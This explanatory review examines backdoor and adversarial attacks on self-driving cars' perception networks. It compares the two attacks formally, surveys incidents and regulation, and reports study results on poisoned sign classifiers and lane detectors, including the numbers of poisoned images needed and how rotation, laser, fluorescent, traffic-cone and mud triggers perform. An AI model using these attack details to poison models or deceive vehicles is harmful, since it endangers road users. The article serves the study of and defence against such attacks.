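A company that hires a contractor to train its model gives that contractor access to everything. Renting computers is safer, but it exposes the model to security flaws in the rented platform. Reese and colleagues cite the security company Wiz, which found flaws in AI platforms run by SAP and Hugging Face that gave it access to other customers' private models or files. An attacker with the same access might be able to replace training images or edit weights.

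Employees could tamper with a model without breaking in, but the insider cases that Reese and colleagues list mostly involve theft, including accusations in 2019 that former Tesla engineers took Autopilot code to a Chinese company. The case closest to sabotage was at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, where an intern allegedly interfered with a model's training by changing code, though few details are public.

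The usual defences are to give employees only the access their jobs require, verify every user continuously, and rebuild the computing environment often so that unauthorised changes do not last. Reese and colleagues point to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, its system for running AI models, as an example. Rebuilding the environment does not remove a backdoor already in the stored weights or training data, so those need their own change records.

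Vehicles could also become a source of tampering if they learn from one another. In federated learning, each car trains a copy of the network on its own data and sends back changes to the weights instead of its recordings. This protects drivers' privacy, but the carmaker cannot review the recordings. Cao and colleagues identified federated learning as a new source of risk in 2022.

*Mirage* also describes a published attack called BadMDA, which targets vehicles that share the internal features of their perception networks. A malicious vehicle sends crafted features while another vehicle's network is adapting to new conditions. The attacker needs inside knowledge of the victim's network, a requirement Parsons and Li consider unrealistic for mainstream driving systems.

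Testing before release is the last opportunity to catch this tampering. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024), a review of how to audit these systems, recommends auditing every production model for backdoors. The auditor should be an independent party with full access to the model, because someone who can only observe its outputs would miss more. But at the time there were no guidelines for such an audit comparable to those for adversarial examples. After release, the weights reach cars as software updates, and a car that checks the manufacturer's signature can reject a swapped file.

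### What has happened so far

As of early December 2026, no one has publicly confirmed a backdoor in the perception model of a road vehicle. The 2024 review also reports no known poisoning incidents. It grades attacks from level I, a weakness shown on an unrelated task, to level IV, a vulnerability that affects a car on the road. Nearly all the poisoning and backdoor attacks it lists are at level II, meaning researchers showed them on a driving task but not in a vehicle. Only a lane-detection backdoor, shown on a small test vehicle, reached level III.

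Reese and colleagues reported in January 2026 that hidden triggers were "not currently being seen in the wild" in AI systems generally. Scans using TrojAI's detectors on models in public repositories had found no coordinated attacks on widely deployed systems. These detectors are imperfect and could have missed a backdoor.

Other kinds of tampering with AI are better documented. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, rates training data poisoning and malware in model files as "realized", but poisoned models only as "demonstrated". According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), "realized" means a real attacker has used the technique in an incident, and "demonstrated" means it has worked in an exercise or on a realistic system. The ratings cover all kinds of AI, including chatbots, and are not evidence about cars.

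The AI Incident Database's *Autonomous vehicle systems* page lists collisions, stalled cars and other malfunctions, and attributes none of them to a backdoor. But a failure caused by a backdoor would look like an ordinary error unless someone examined the network. The database also mentions reports that Waymo cars passed stopped school buses at least 19 times. Nothing in the entry suggests tampering, but a backdoor would also cause repeated failures in one specific situation, so investigators cannot rule one out from the pattern of errors alone.

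The OECD's *Hesai Lidar Malfunction Disrupts US Autonomous Fleets Amid National Security Concerns* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor with an AI-written summary, describes a firmware error at Hesai, a Chinese lidar maker, that disrupted several US fleets for more than 24 hours. The error was accidental, but a backdoor in a widely used perception network could also spread from one supplier to several fleets.

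### Rules and standards

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. It covers data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples, as The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.15* summarizes. The article doesn't define what level is appropriate, but it requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks for measuring accuracy and robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in these provisions.

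The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, and to 2 August 2028 for products covered by the safety laws in Annex I.

Even then, Article 15 will affect most cars only indirectly, through later vehicle legislation. According to the recitals to the amendment, the Act applies together with the product laws in Section A of Annex I. The vehicle approval laws are in Section B. For products covered by those laws, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new technical rules.

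UN Regulation 155 has covered all new cars in the EU since July 2024. To get a vehicle approved, a manufacturer needs a certified system for managing cybersecurity during development, production and use. It must also show how it manages risks from suppliers and service providers, which presumably include annotation firms. But the regulation's list of example threats dates from 2020 and deals with hacked servers, communications and software updates. The regulation does not explicitly require a manufacturer to test a perception network for backdoors. The United States does not apply it.

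In 2021, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the EU's Joint Research Centre published *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, by Dede, Hamon and colleagues. Its non-binding recommendations include continuous checks that nobody has maliciously altered training data, and AI security policies that extend to third-party providers. Dede, Hamon and colleagues also suggested compliance with Regulation 155 as one way to secure the supply chain.

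The international standards are also voluntary unless a contract or law requires them. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, including the quality of training data, but it mainly addresses errors and weaknesses that arise without an attacker. A separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers deliberate attacks as part of vehicle cybersecurity engineering, including how manufacturers and suppliers divide responsibility for that work. Of the three documents, NIST's taxonomy describes data poisoning and backdoors in the most detail, but it is a general guide to attacks on AI and their mitigations and has no specific requirements for cars.

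## How a backdoor differs from an adversarial example

Someone who attacks with an adversarial example leaves the finished network unchanged and searches for an input that it gets wrong. The attacker does not need access to the carmaker's supply chain through an annotation firm, a training contractor or anyone else, and the training recordings and labels can all be genuine.

Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, write the two attacks as similar minimisation problems. With the symbols used above for training, an adversarial example is

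$$x^{adv} = \arg\min_{x \in \mathcal{B}(x_0)} \mathcal{L}\left(F_\Theta(x), \tilde{z}\right)$$

Here $x_0$ is the original image, for instance of a stop sign, and $\tilde{z}$ is the label the attacker wants. The set $\mathcal{B}(x_0)$ contains the images the attacker may use, such as all those in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount. The weights $\Theta$ are fixed, and the attacker looks for the best image. A backdoor attacker looks for weights instead:

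$$\Theta^{adv} = \arg\min_{\Theta \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathcal{L}\left(F_\Theta(x + \tau), \tilde{z}\right)\right]$$

The trigger $\tau$ is applied to every image x, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over those images. The set $\mathcal{G}$ contains only weights that produce nearly the same outputs as an honestly trained network on ordinary images. In most backdoor attacks, the attacker chooses $\tau$ in advance, for example a yellow square.

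The toy classifier from the discussion of training answers "stop" when a·s + b·t is positive, and s is +2 for a stop sign. Without a backdoor, b is 0, so a yellow square has no effect and the attacker has to lower s. Suppose s is a sum over 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who knows the weights can shift every pixel by 3% of the brightness range in whichever direction lowers the sum. Then s falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 3, from +2 to −1, and the answer flips. Random noise of the same size would typically move s by only about 0.03, because most of the shifts cancel out, so the attacker needs to know a good deal about the network. With a backdoor, training has already set b to −4, and anyone can flip the answer with a yellow sticky note.

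Pang and colleagues also explain the trade-offs of each attack. The attacker wants the network to give the wrong answer, the input to look unchanged and the network's other answers to stay the same. No attack achieves all of this perfectly. An adversarial example changes the input. Some poisoning attacks change the network so that it misreads particular unaltered images. A backdoor changes both the input and the network, and each change can be small. In one experiment in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, the trigger was a single pixel.

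### The two attacks compared

| | Adversarial example | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | After training | Before or during training, and usually again on the road |
| Access needed | The scene, and the network or a similar one to search against | Training data, code or weights, and usually the scene |
| Where the pattern comes from | A search | Usually the attacker's free choice |
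| Works in other scenes | Only if the search allowed for them | Usually, if the poisoned samples were varied |
| Works on other networks | Sometimes | Only on networks with the same tampering in their history |
| Effect on an untampered network | The intended mistake | Usually little or none |
| Ordinary validation | Does not reveal it | Does not reveal it |
| Remedy | Make the network or the car more robust | Remove the backdoor, or retrain from clean data and weights |

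The rest of the car reacts the same way to a perception error whatever its cause, so investigators with only a crash log may be unable to tell whether a backdoor or an adversarial example caused the error. They would need to test the object from the scene on a second, independently trained network.

The lane-detection backdoor by Han and colleagues shows the result such a test would give. They trained four lane detectors, each with a different algorithm, on the same dataset, which included poisoned samples with two traffic cones. On images with the cones, the predicted direction of travel was wrong by 18.5 to 25.7 degrees on average, depending on the algorithm. Detectors trained on clean data were off by 0.8 to 3.1 degrees on the same kind of image, so the large errors came from the poisoned training data and not from the cones alone.

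Some backdoors work without anyone altering the input, which an adversarial example always requires. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* gives the example of a trigger that appears in traffic without the attacker's help, a car in a rare colour. With such a trigger, the attacker can't choose when or where the failure happens, but leaves no sticker behind.

Ordinary validation misses both attacks, but a carmaker can do more about adversarial examples because it has everything the attacker has. Before release, it can run published searches for adversarial examples on its own network and see how often they succeed. The success rate is a minimum estimate of the weakness, since a better search might do more damage. The same searches might uncover a backdoor's trigger, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the network has no backdoor.

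A carmaker can remove a backdoor by discarding the network and training a new one on clean data, but someone still has to find out how the backdoor got in, or the next version may have it too. Retraining doesn't help much against adversarial examples, because a new network trained on clean data will have weaknesses of its own. Engineers can make these attacks harder by training on adversarial examples or checking the input, but they have no network without such weaknesses to go back to.

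*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), a theoretical paper, describes backdoors that work only for someone with a secret key, whereas anyone can search for adversarial examples. These backdoors also need much smaller changes to the input. For an input with d numbers, the required change grows roughly as the square root of d for natural adversarial examples and as a small power of d for the backdoor. If d is a million and the power is 0.1, those values are about 1,000 and 4. A plain physical trigger needs no key, so anyone who learns that a yellow square works can use a sticky note.

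### Stickers on signs

Eykholt and colleagues fooled a classifier with stickers on a stop sign. By 2018 they had a version of the attack for object detectors, with a reported success rate of 63.5%. Wang and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description and got 60.5%, so the result holds up under the original conditions. But when the original researchers tested the stickers on a different network from the one used to compute them, the success rate was 18.9%.

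Tests on real cars are of this second kind, because carmakers keep their networks secret. In tests presented at a security conference in February 2025, Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024. One recognised only stop signs, two only speed limit signs, and one both, which gives five combinations of car and sign. The researchers rebuilt three published attacks that hide a sign and computed each attack against two publicly available networks, giving 30 test set-ups. They drove towards the signs three times per set-up, at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park in afternoon sun.

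Two set-ups worked, one of them the Eykholt attack. Both hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs, a much better result than in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar networks, but neither affected that car's reading of speed limit signs. The attack with the best published success rate on unfamiliar networks, 89.8%, failed in every run.

The memory for detected signs, which Wang and colleagues suggest is one major reason for these failures, cannot explain all of them. To test for it, they showed each of the four cars a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the cars still reacted as if the sign were there. The fourth had no such memory but resisted all six attacks they tried on it, and the one car that the stickers fooled did have the memory. At least for these two cars, differences between the networks must have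 mattered more.

The tests also included only three runs per set-up. An attack that hides a sign on 30% of approaches would fail three times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the 28 failures could conceal an occasional weakness. The tests do rule out the reliable, general attack that the original success rates suggested. Similarly, Wang and colleagues calculate that some published attacks with success rates of about 50% to 90% drop to 6.6% or less if the sign has to stay hidden for the whole approach, even when the attacker knows the network's details.

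Attacks that make a false sign appear have done much better on commercial cars. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested images that look like a logo or graffiti to people but that a sign-recognition network classifies as a traffic sign. The images succeeded 83.3% of the time across different distances, angles, lighting and sign types. The rate was 97% on the systems of two leading car brands, with two types of sign. In a driving simulation, the images caused an unnecessary emergency stop every time, while images from earlier methods never did.

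These results do not contradict those of Wang and colleagues. The cars remember signs, so they need to detect a false one only once. If a car has ten independent chances to detect a false sign and each succeeds one time in five, it registers the sign on about 89% of approaches. Ma and colleagues point out that a false 5 km/h limit on a motorway could make a car brake suddenly and cause a rear-end collision. But their tests cover only two brands and don't show that anyone can make a car miss a real stop sign.

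### Patches on the road, and lidar

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) tested an adversarial patch that looks like a dirty road repair and can make a car drift out of its lane. The patch targets OpenPilot's lane centering, the function that steers to keep a car in its lane. OpenPilot is open-source driver-assistance software that owners can install in more than 80 car models by mounting a dashcam. The researchers used recordings from the official OpenPilot dashcam and chose short stretches without traffic ahead, where they could conveniently place a patch.

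To look like dirt, the patch is limited to shades of grey, and the pattern can cover only part of its area. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) says the attack has high success rates but needs full access to the target network and considerable effort to lay the patch. Full access is easy to get for open-source software but hard to get for most cars on sale. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021), which uses the same patch to test a defence, assumes an attacker who knows the victim's system and can drive the same car model to collect data.

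Simpler attacks have worked on a production car. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models* cites one study in which a few small stickers on a road without lane markings led a Tesla Model S into the adjacent lane, and another in which a drone projected false lane lines at night with a similar result. These attacks are close to deception, because a line of stickers resembles a lane marking and a detector that follows it is doing roughly what it was trained to do.

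Adversarial examples also exist for lidar, which doesn't detect the images on stickers. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) surveys 19 physical attacks on lidar perception. Some fake the sensor's laser echoes, while others place reflective or specially shaped objects near the road. Combining lidar with cameras helps, assuming at least one sensor is reliable at any moment. An attack that fools both breaks that assumption, and a backdoor in the network that fuses their data could too.

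### Which attack is more practical on real roads?

Han and colleagues argue that adversarial attacks may be impractical on real roads. Changing the camera image inside the car requires access to its software while it drives. Physical patterns look so strange that people easily notice them. An attack on lane detection may work on one road and fail on the next because the surroundings change. For these reasons, they developed a backdoor triggered by traffic cones, which look normal anywhere.

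*Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World*, a survey of more than 50 physical attacks by Chi, Msahli and colleagues, supports part of this. It lists similar difficulties: printers can't reproduce some colours, the light changes, and the viewing angle shifts as the car moves. The 28 failures in 30 set-ups are strong evidence that attacks on one network often don't work on another. The physical difficulties are easier for a backdoor attacker, because an everyday object used as the trigger doesn't depend on exact printed colours.

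The objection that adversarial examples look strange has held up less well. The dirty-road patch already looked like dirt when Han and colleagues wrote in 2022, and the images Ma and colleagues tested pass for advertising. Chi and colleagues also describe how an attacker can get around the secrecy of commercial networks by practising on an open-source network that does the same job, or by buying the same sensors or even the same car. The Tesla experiments and the tests by Ma and colleagues succeeded on cars that people can buy. Han and colleagues tested their backdoor on two research vehicles, with networks they had trained themselves, and did not test an adversarial attack on the same vehicles for comparison.

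The main reply to Han and colleagues is that a backdoor attacker must first interfere with training. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Eugene Bagdasaryan and Vitaly Shmatikov call a pixel-pattern backdoor a weaker version of a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that makes a network misclassify almost any input. Both have the same effect, but the backdoor attacker has to change the network as well as the input. If an adversarial patch is enough, poisoning the training data is unnecessary. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also see advantages in backdoors, since the trigger can be much smaller or need no change to the scene at all, and a backdoor can make the network do something more complicated than give one wrong label.

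Which attack is more practical depends on the attacker. An outsider cannot poison a carmaker's data, so the relevant threat from one is an adversarial example, most plausibly a printed false sign. A dishonest data supplier has the access that Han and colleagues assume, and may prefer a backdoor because it can produce failures that are hard to cause with an adversarial patch, such as an ordinary pair of cones sending a car out of its lane. However, months may pass between delivery of the data and release of the network, and the supplier can't check that the carmaker used the poisoned samples until the cars are on the road. An attacker using an adversarial example can test it beforehand on a purchased car.

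When a carmaker retrains its network, an adversarial patch made for the old version may stop working, so the attacker would have to find a new one. But a backdoor probably comes back with each retraining as long as the poisoned samples stay in the dataset.

### Where the boundary blurs

Universal perturbations and adversarial patches behave much like triggers. The same patch works on many images and can lead to the same wrong label each time. Nobody could tell from the car's outputs alone whether the patch activates a backdoor planted during training or whether someone found the patch by searching a clean network.

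Some attackers combine the two methods. Pang and colleagues describe backdoor attacks in which the attacker fixes the trigger's shape, for instance a company logo, but computes its pixel values from the network, as in an adversarial attack. These are still backdoors because the attacker also changes the network's weights. The researchers found in their experiments that changing both the input and the weights achieved more than changing either alone. A carmaker that tests separately for resistance to adversarial examples and for backdoors could therefore underestimate an attacker who uses both.

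Defenders can use the overlap too. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019), researchers plant "trapdoors" in their own network with much the same methods that attackers use for backdoors. A backdoor is a shortcut from almost any input to one label, so a search for adversarial examples is likely to find it. The defender knows what the trapdoor looks like and can recognise inputs that use it. A trapdoor is itself a backdoor under the definition of hidden behaviour put in during training, even though its purpose is protective.

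In the TrojAI programme's tests on traffic-sign networks, Reese and colleagues also found that searches for adversarial patches often rediscovered planted triggers. They searched for patches that make a network misread signs, both on networks with a planted backdoor and on clean ones. On the backdoored networks, they examined small patches on the sign itself that succeeded more than 80% of the time. Where the sign type under attack had a planted trigger, 73% of these patches caused the same wrong label as that trigger. Most of them also looked like it.

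### Honest networks with trigger-like weaknesses

The distinction is harder to draw when a network nobody has tampered with has a weakness that looks like a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural vulnerabilities rather than "natural Trojans" because "Trojan" implies intent. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) aims to show that most types of planted backdoor have a natural counterpart in networks trained normally on clean data. In one ordinary downloaded image classifier, for example, the researchers found a small patch that acts like the trigger of a planted backdoor.

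Estimates of how common such weaknesses are vary widely. According to *EX-RAY* (2021), up to 40% of the 552 clean models in the second round of TrojAI's detection contest had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from planted ones. Reese and colleagues counted a clean model as a suspect only if at least half of the competing teams' best detectors had misjudged it, and they found only 2 suspects among the 72 clean test models from the same round. Their count therefore leaves out any model with a trigger-like weakness that most teams correctly judged clean. In most other rounds, 4% to 14% of clean models were suspects. Suspects tended to have had stronger adversarial training than other clean models, though not in every round, and Reese and colleagues did not establish that it was the cause.

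Patch tests on traffic-sign networks directly compare the strength of natural and planted weaknesses. The images were 256 by 256 pixels, each with one sign on a background. Large patches often succeeded on both clean and poisoned networks, apparently because the network treated the patch as the main sign. Patches that cover 5% to 15% of the sign give the fairest comparison with the planted triggers. After the researchers excluded patches that rediscovered a planted trigger, these small patches had similar success rates on clean and poisoned networks, and none succeeded more than 80% of the time. The planted triggers, by design, almost always worked.

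Most of the effect came from the search. At the small size, patches of random noise or a piece of an unfamiliar sign almost always succeeded less than 10% of the time, although a plain black patch on the sign occasionally did better. Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack, mainly because they are much more reliable. Their search tried five random starting points per network, and a more thorough one might have found stronger natural patches, so the gap could be smaller than it looks. The gap could also be smaller for a backdoor that an outsider plants with a few poisoned samples, because TrojAI's engineers completely controlled training and aimed for near-perfect triggers.

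Natural vulnerabilities do not have to be patches. Reese and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to tell schools from military bases in aerial photographs. Schools usually have playing fields and bases usually don't, so the network may label a base with a football pitch as a school. An adversary who knew this could build a pitch. To find such weaknesses, they compare error rates on images of the same class that differ in one attribute:

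$$S = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

In this formula, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the error rates with and without the attribute, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of images, and $p$ is the combined error rate. Suppose a sign classifier misreads 9 of 100 stop signs in wet weather and 12 of 400 in dry weather. The error rates are 9% and 3%, the combined rate is 4.2%, and $S$ is about 2.7. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so wet signs are probably a real weakness.

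Reese and colleagues suggest scoring the whole network by its largest S over all attributes and classes. If engineers check 200 independent combinations on a network with no such weaknesses, at least one S will still reach 2.7 about half the time. They would need a stricter threshold, or fresh images to confirm the result. The method also works only for attributes that someone has recorded. A check on weather, time of day and sign condition would miss a planted yellow square, unless some test images included the square and their labels mentioned it.

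*EX-RAY* argues that the distinction between natural and planted backdoors matters for what users do next. Two classes that look alike, such as similar bird species, may always have a natural backdoor between them, and it would be unfair to blame the developer for it. A user can keep such a network and add safeguards. A driving equivalent would be two speed limit signs that differ in one digit, where a small mark can make one number look much like the other. A planted backdoor means that someone has interfered with the training, and the same person may have tampered with other models.

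Comparing the suspect network with a second one, trained on different data, can help distinguish a planted backdoor from a natural weakness. If both fail on the same patch, the cause is probably the similarity of the signs or a cue common in road images. If only the suspect network fails, the patch may be a planted trigger, but it may also be a quirk of that network, so the engineers then have to examine its training data. The second network has to be independent, because two networks trained on the same poisoned public dataset would share the backdoor, and the comparison would make it look natural.

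## What triggers look like on the road

An attacker editing image files can put an identical yellow square on every stop sign, but a sticker on a real road covers fewer pixels the farther away it is. Its shape and colour in the image also change with the viewing angle and the light. A physical trigger has to work despite these changes.

Suppose a car's camera shows an object one metre wide as 100 pixels at a distance of 10 metres. A 10 cm sticker is then 20 pixels wide at 5 metres, 5 pixels at 20 metres and 2 pixels at 50 metres. Software usually shrinks the image before it reaches the network. Han and colleagues tested lane detectors on recordings of 1,280 by 720 pixels, and one detector takes images of only 320 by 180. At that size, the sticker at 20 metres is little more than one pixel wide. Motion blur and noise in poor light also degrade the image, as does compression when the car stores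 it.

A physical trigger should also look ordinary, because annotators may inspect the poisoned images and drivers may notice the real object. Like any trigger, it should rarely occur by chance, but most things that look ordinary on a road are common there. Han and colleagues therefore used ordinary objects in an unusual arrangement, with two traffic cones close together in the next lane, one standing and one lying on its side. They searched common traffic datasets for this pattern and did not find it.

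A trigger that requires an exact arrangement of objects, such as a pair of traffic cones, rarely appears by chance, but it is easy to disrupt. If the wind moves a cone or the car sees the pair from an unusual direction, the image may no longer match what the network learned. A looser trigger, such as any patch of brown dirt, works in more situations, but dirt that no attacker placed can also set it off.

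In the studies described here, a trigger must still work when the weather disturbs it, but the weather is not itself the trigger. Rain, for example, would be too common to make a good one.

### Triggers on traffic signs

The simplest trigger is a sticker. Gu and colleagues used a Post-it note, which they photographed once on a real stop sign. Later researchers looked for triggers that are less conspicuous or easier to control.

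In *Just Rotate it*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) used the rotation of a sign as the trigger, so nothing had to be added to the sign. Their attacker can add falsely labelled images to the training set but does not control the training. They trained a classifier on about 39,000 images of 43 types of German sign, including a few rotated stop signs labelled as 20 km/h limits. With only four poisoned images, the model classified 69% of stop signs rotated by 45 degrees as 20 km/h limits, while its accuracy on ordinary signs stayed at about 97.6%.

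They then turned a real stop sign to four angles and took 30 photographs at each, against the same background. With about 20 poisoned images in the training set, the attack success rates, in percent, were:

| Angle of the sign | Rotated image files | Photographs of the real sign |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 65.9 | 52.2 |
| 30° | 87.2 | 87.8 |
| 45° | 90.0 | 94.4 |
| 90° | 92.5 | 87.8 |

The 15-degree trigger is the least conspicuous and the least reliable. Wu and colleagues suspect this is because many ordinary photographs show slightly tilted signs, so the network also learns the correct label for signs at nearly the same angle. They do not report how often a classifier without the Trojan reads a rotated stop sign as a 20 km/h limit, so the table has no baseline.

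The sign's angle doesn't have to be exact. In a version of the attack that used many types of sign, a network poisoned with signs rotated 90 degrees gave the attacker's label at least half the time for any angle between about 75 and 110 degrees. This tolerance makes the attack easier to carry out, but a sign knocked crooked by a lorry could also activate the backdoor.

Wu and colleagues also degraded their photographs to imitate camera flaws. Heavy compression or noise lowered the success rate by at most 10 points, while blur lowered it by about 30. Blur is probably the more important problem on a moving car, but the photographs showed a stationary sign.

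Developers can make this trigger much weaker by randomly rotating their training images. Rotations of up to 45 degrees in either direction cut the attack's success rate to about 1% or less for triggers within that range, but a 90-degree trigger still worked in at least 73% of cases. Rotations through the full circle stopped the attack at every angle, but Wu and colleagues warn that such rotations usually lower ordinary accuracy, because some signs change meaning when turned.

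In *LaserGuider*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the spot of a laser pointer as the trigger. They added simulated spots to 5% of about 16,000 training images of Chinese signs and labelled those images "stop and yield". They tested the classifier on 676 photographs of real signs in city streets. One person shone a laser at the sign from more than 30 metres away while another photographed it with a phone from 5 to 30 metres. The attack succeeded 90.5% of the time with red spots, 93.2% with green and 95.3% with blue. A classifier trained without the trigger never gave the attacker's label.

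These rates are probably higher than the attack would achieve on new photographs. The first version succeeded less than 40% of the time. Xu and colleagues then varied the appearance of the simulated spots and kept the settings that worked best on the same photographs they used for the final result. The chosen settings also worked on three other networks, with success rates from 71% to 99.5%, so the result isn't specific to one network, although those tests used the same photographs.

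The laser failed in two ways. An overexposed blue spot looked like a slanted arrow, and the classifier labeled the sign "motor vehicle lane", a real sign that has such an arrow. Other spots were too bright or too dim to have any effect. Xu and colleagues expect lasers to work in strong light, rain and fog, but they do not report success rates by weather. They also cropped every photograph so that the sign filled most of it, which makes the task easier than finding a small sign in a full road scene.

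The trigger in *FIGhost* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a heart drawn in fluorescent ink, which is transparent until an ultraviolet lamp makes it glow red. The glowing heart passes for graffiti. This attack requires far more access than the one in the rotation study, because the attacker must control the whole training process, publish the finished model for others to download, and reach the sign beforehand to paint it.

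The tests covered two object detectors and two vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. In separate tests, the trigger, a glowing drawing, was meant to make the network miss a sign, detect a stop sign on a blank board, or misread a sign. The test set had 104 phone photographs, taken with the camera and the lamp both 5 metres from the sign. The lowest success rate for any combination of model, dataset and goal was 94.2%, or 98 of the 104 photographs. The light level was 1,000 lux, about that of an overcast day. Direct sunlight can be up to a hundred times brighter, which makes a glowing drawing harder to see.

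The attack's success rate fell sharply when the camera was more than 20 metres from the sign. Yuan and colleagues argue that this matters little because a car acts on a sign only once it is close enough to read it. That is true if the trigger and the sign become readable at the same distance. But a car that has a better camera and remembers signs might read the sign at 40 metres, before the trigger takes effect. The distance limit matters less for an attacker who wants the car to see a false sign.

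### Two traffic cones and four lane detectors

To poison a sign classifier, an attacker can change the labels on training images. A lane detector outputs lane boundaries as lists of points, so Han and colleagues falsified the lane lines instead. In their poisoned images, which contain two traffic cones as the trigger, the annotated lines bend towards the neighbouring lane.

The attacker in this study does not know which kind of lane detector the developer will train, so the same poisoned images were used to train four kinds. SCNN decides for every pixel whether it belongs to a lane boundary. LaneATT starts from preset lines and adjusts them to the road. UltraFast picks the most likely position of each boundary in each row of the image. PolyLaneNet outputs the coefficients of a curve for each boundary.

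Han and colleagues poisoned between 20 and 100 of the 3,626 labelled training images (0.6% to 2.8%) in TuSimple, a public collection of motorway recordings. They tested each detector on 50 clean images and on the same 50 images with the cones inserted.

They measured the error as an angle between the true and the predicted direction of travel:

$$\alpha = \arccos \frac{\overrightarrow{P_s P_g} \cdot \overrightarrow{P_s P_t}}{\lVert \overrightarrow{P_s P_g} \rVert \, \lVert \overrightarrow{P_s P_t} \rVert}$$

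Here $P_s$ is the position of the car, $P_g$ is the midpoint between the far ends of the two true lane boundaries, and $P_t$ is the same midpoint for the predicted boundaries. If the true midpoint is 300 pixels straight ahead of the car in the image and the predicted one is 130 pixels to the left of it, $\alpha$ is about 23 degrees. Because these are points in the image, the angle is not the angle through which the car would turn. On images with the cones, the average errors in degrees were:

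| Detector | Honest version | 20 poisoned images | 60 poisoned images | 100 poisoned images | Average of all poisoned versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 1.2 | 22.3 | 22.9 | 24.6 | 23.1 |
| LaneATT | 0.9 | 24.6 | 26.1 | 25.4 | 25.7 |
| UltraFast | 0.8 | 15.8 | 19.6 | 20.8 | 18.5 |
| PolyLaneNet | 3.1 | 23.4 | 23.6 | 24.6 | 24.0 |

On clean images, the detectors with a backdoor were off by 0.5 to 2.8 degrees, about the same as those without one. For three of the four detectors, 20 poisoned images did nearly as much damage as 100.

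With only 50 test images, small differences in the table mean little. If the error varied by 15 degrees from image to image, each average would be uncertain by about 2 degrees. That is far too little to explain the gap between the clean detectors and the others, but it could explain most of the differences between the results for 20 and 100 poisoned images.

An average angle also doesn't show how often the attack works. An average of 23 degrees could mean an error of 23 degrees on every image, or 38 degrees on 60% of images and almost none on the rest. Han and colleagues mention a success rate of about 96% in their introduction, but their main results are all in degrees. For their second attack, they checked all the test images but report only that it worked on most of them.

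The second attack uses the images that change when software shrinks them. When shrunk, an image of an ordinary road without cones becomes a different scene with cones, so the correct lane lines no longer fit. The attacker has to know or guess which shrinking method the developer uses. On images with the cones, the poisoned detectors' average errors were 21.3 to 34.9 degrees, compared with 0.7 to 4.3 degrees for clean detectors. Han and colleagues suggest comparing each image before and after shrinking as a defence, but did not test this.

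Han and colleagues also tested the attacks with real cones, in a car park and on an ordinary road, using two research vehicles: a development kit for Baidu's Apollo self-driving software and a small unmanned ground vehicle. In one trial, the ground vehicle mistook a right-hand bend for a left-hand one, turned left and hit the trees beside the road. The trials show that real cones can activate a backdoor learned from edited images and that the error can affect the steering. How reliably this happens remains unknown, because the trials are presented only as example pictures and videos, without the number of attempts or a success rate.

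Han and colleagues conclude that their attacks are robust against existing defences, but they tested only two. The first, fine-pruning, removes neurons that are mostly inactive on ordinary images and then retrains the network briefly. On SCNN, removing a few neurons left the backdoor working, and removing many ruined the detector on clean images as well. The second, median filtering, replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours to undo the hidden change in the shrunken images, but the cones were still visible afterwards. Two other well-known defences, Neural Cleanse and STRIP, rely on output classes, which lane detectors don't have, so a carmaker can't simply reuse defences that worked on sign classifiers.

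### Dirt, changing views and weather

A moving car sees the cones from a different position in every frame, but Han and colleagues did not vary the viewing position in their image tests. Zhang, Liu and colleagues set out to measure the effect of this movement in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024). They also proposed an attack, BadLANE, whose trigger is a shapeless patch of brown pixels that looks like mud. Because the patch has no fixed shape or place, the network learns to respond to the colour and amount of the mud. The training images also included triggers under simulated sunlight, shadow, rain and snow.

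Zhang and colleagues used a different measure of success. Their attacker wants every lane line to shift 60 pixels sideways, and the success rate is the share of predicted lane points within 20 pixels of these false positions. They rebuilt the cone attack for comparison. For LaneATT, the success rates in percent were:

| Change to the test images | Two cones | Mud (BadLANE) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 94.4 |
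| Trigger in another place | 55.3 | 86.5 |
| Another viewpoint | 64.1 | 94.4 |
| Another size | 92.7 | 93.0 |
| Sunlight | 51.4 | 92.0 |
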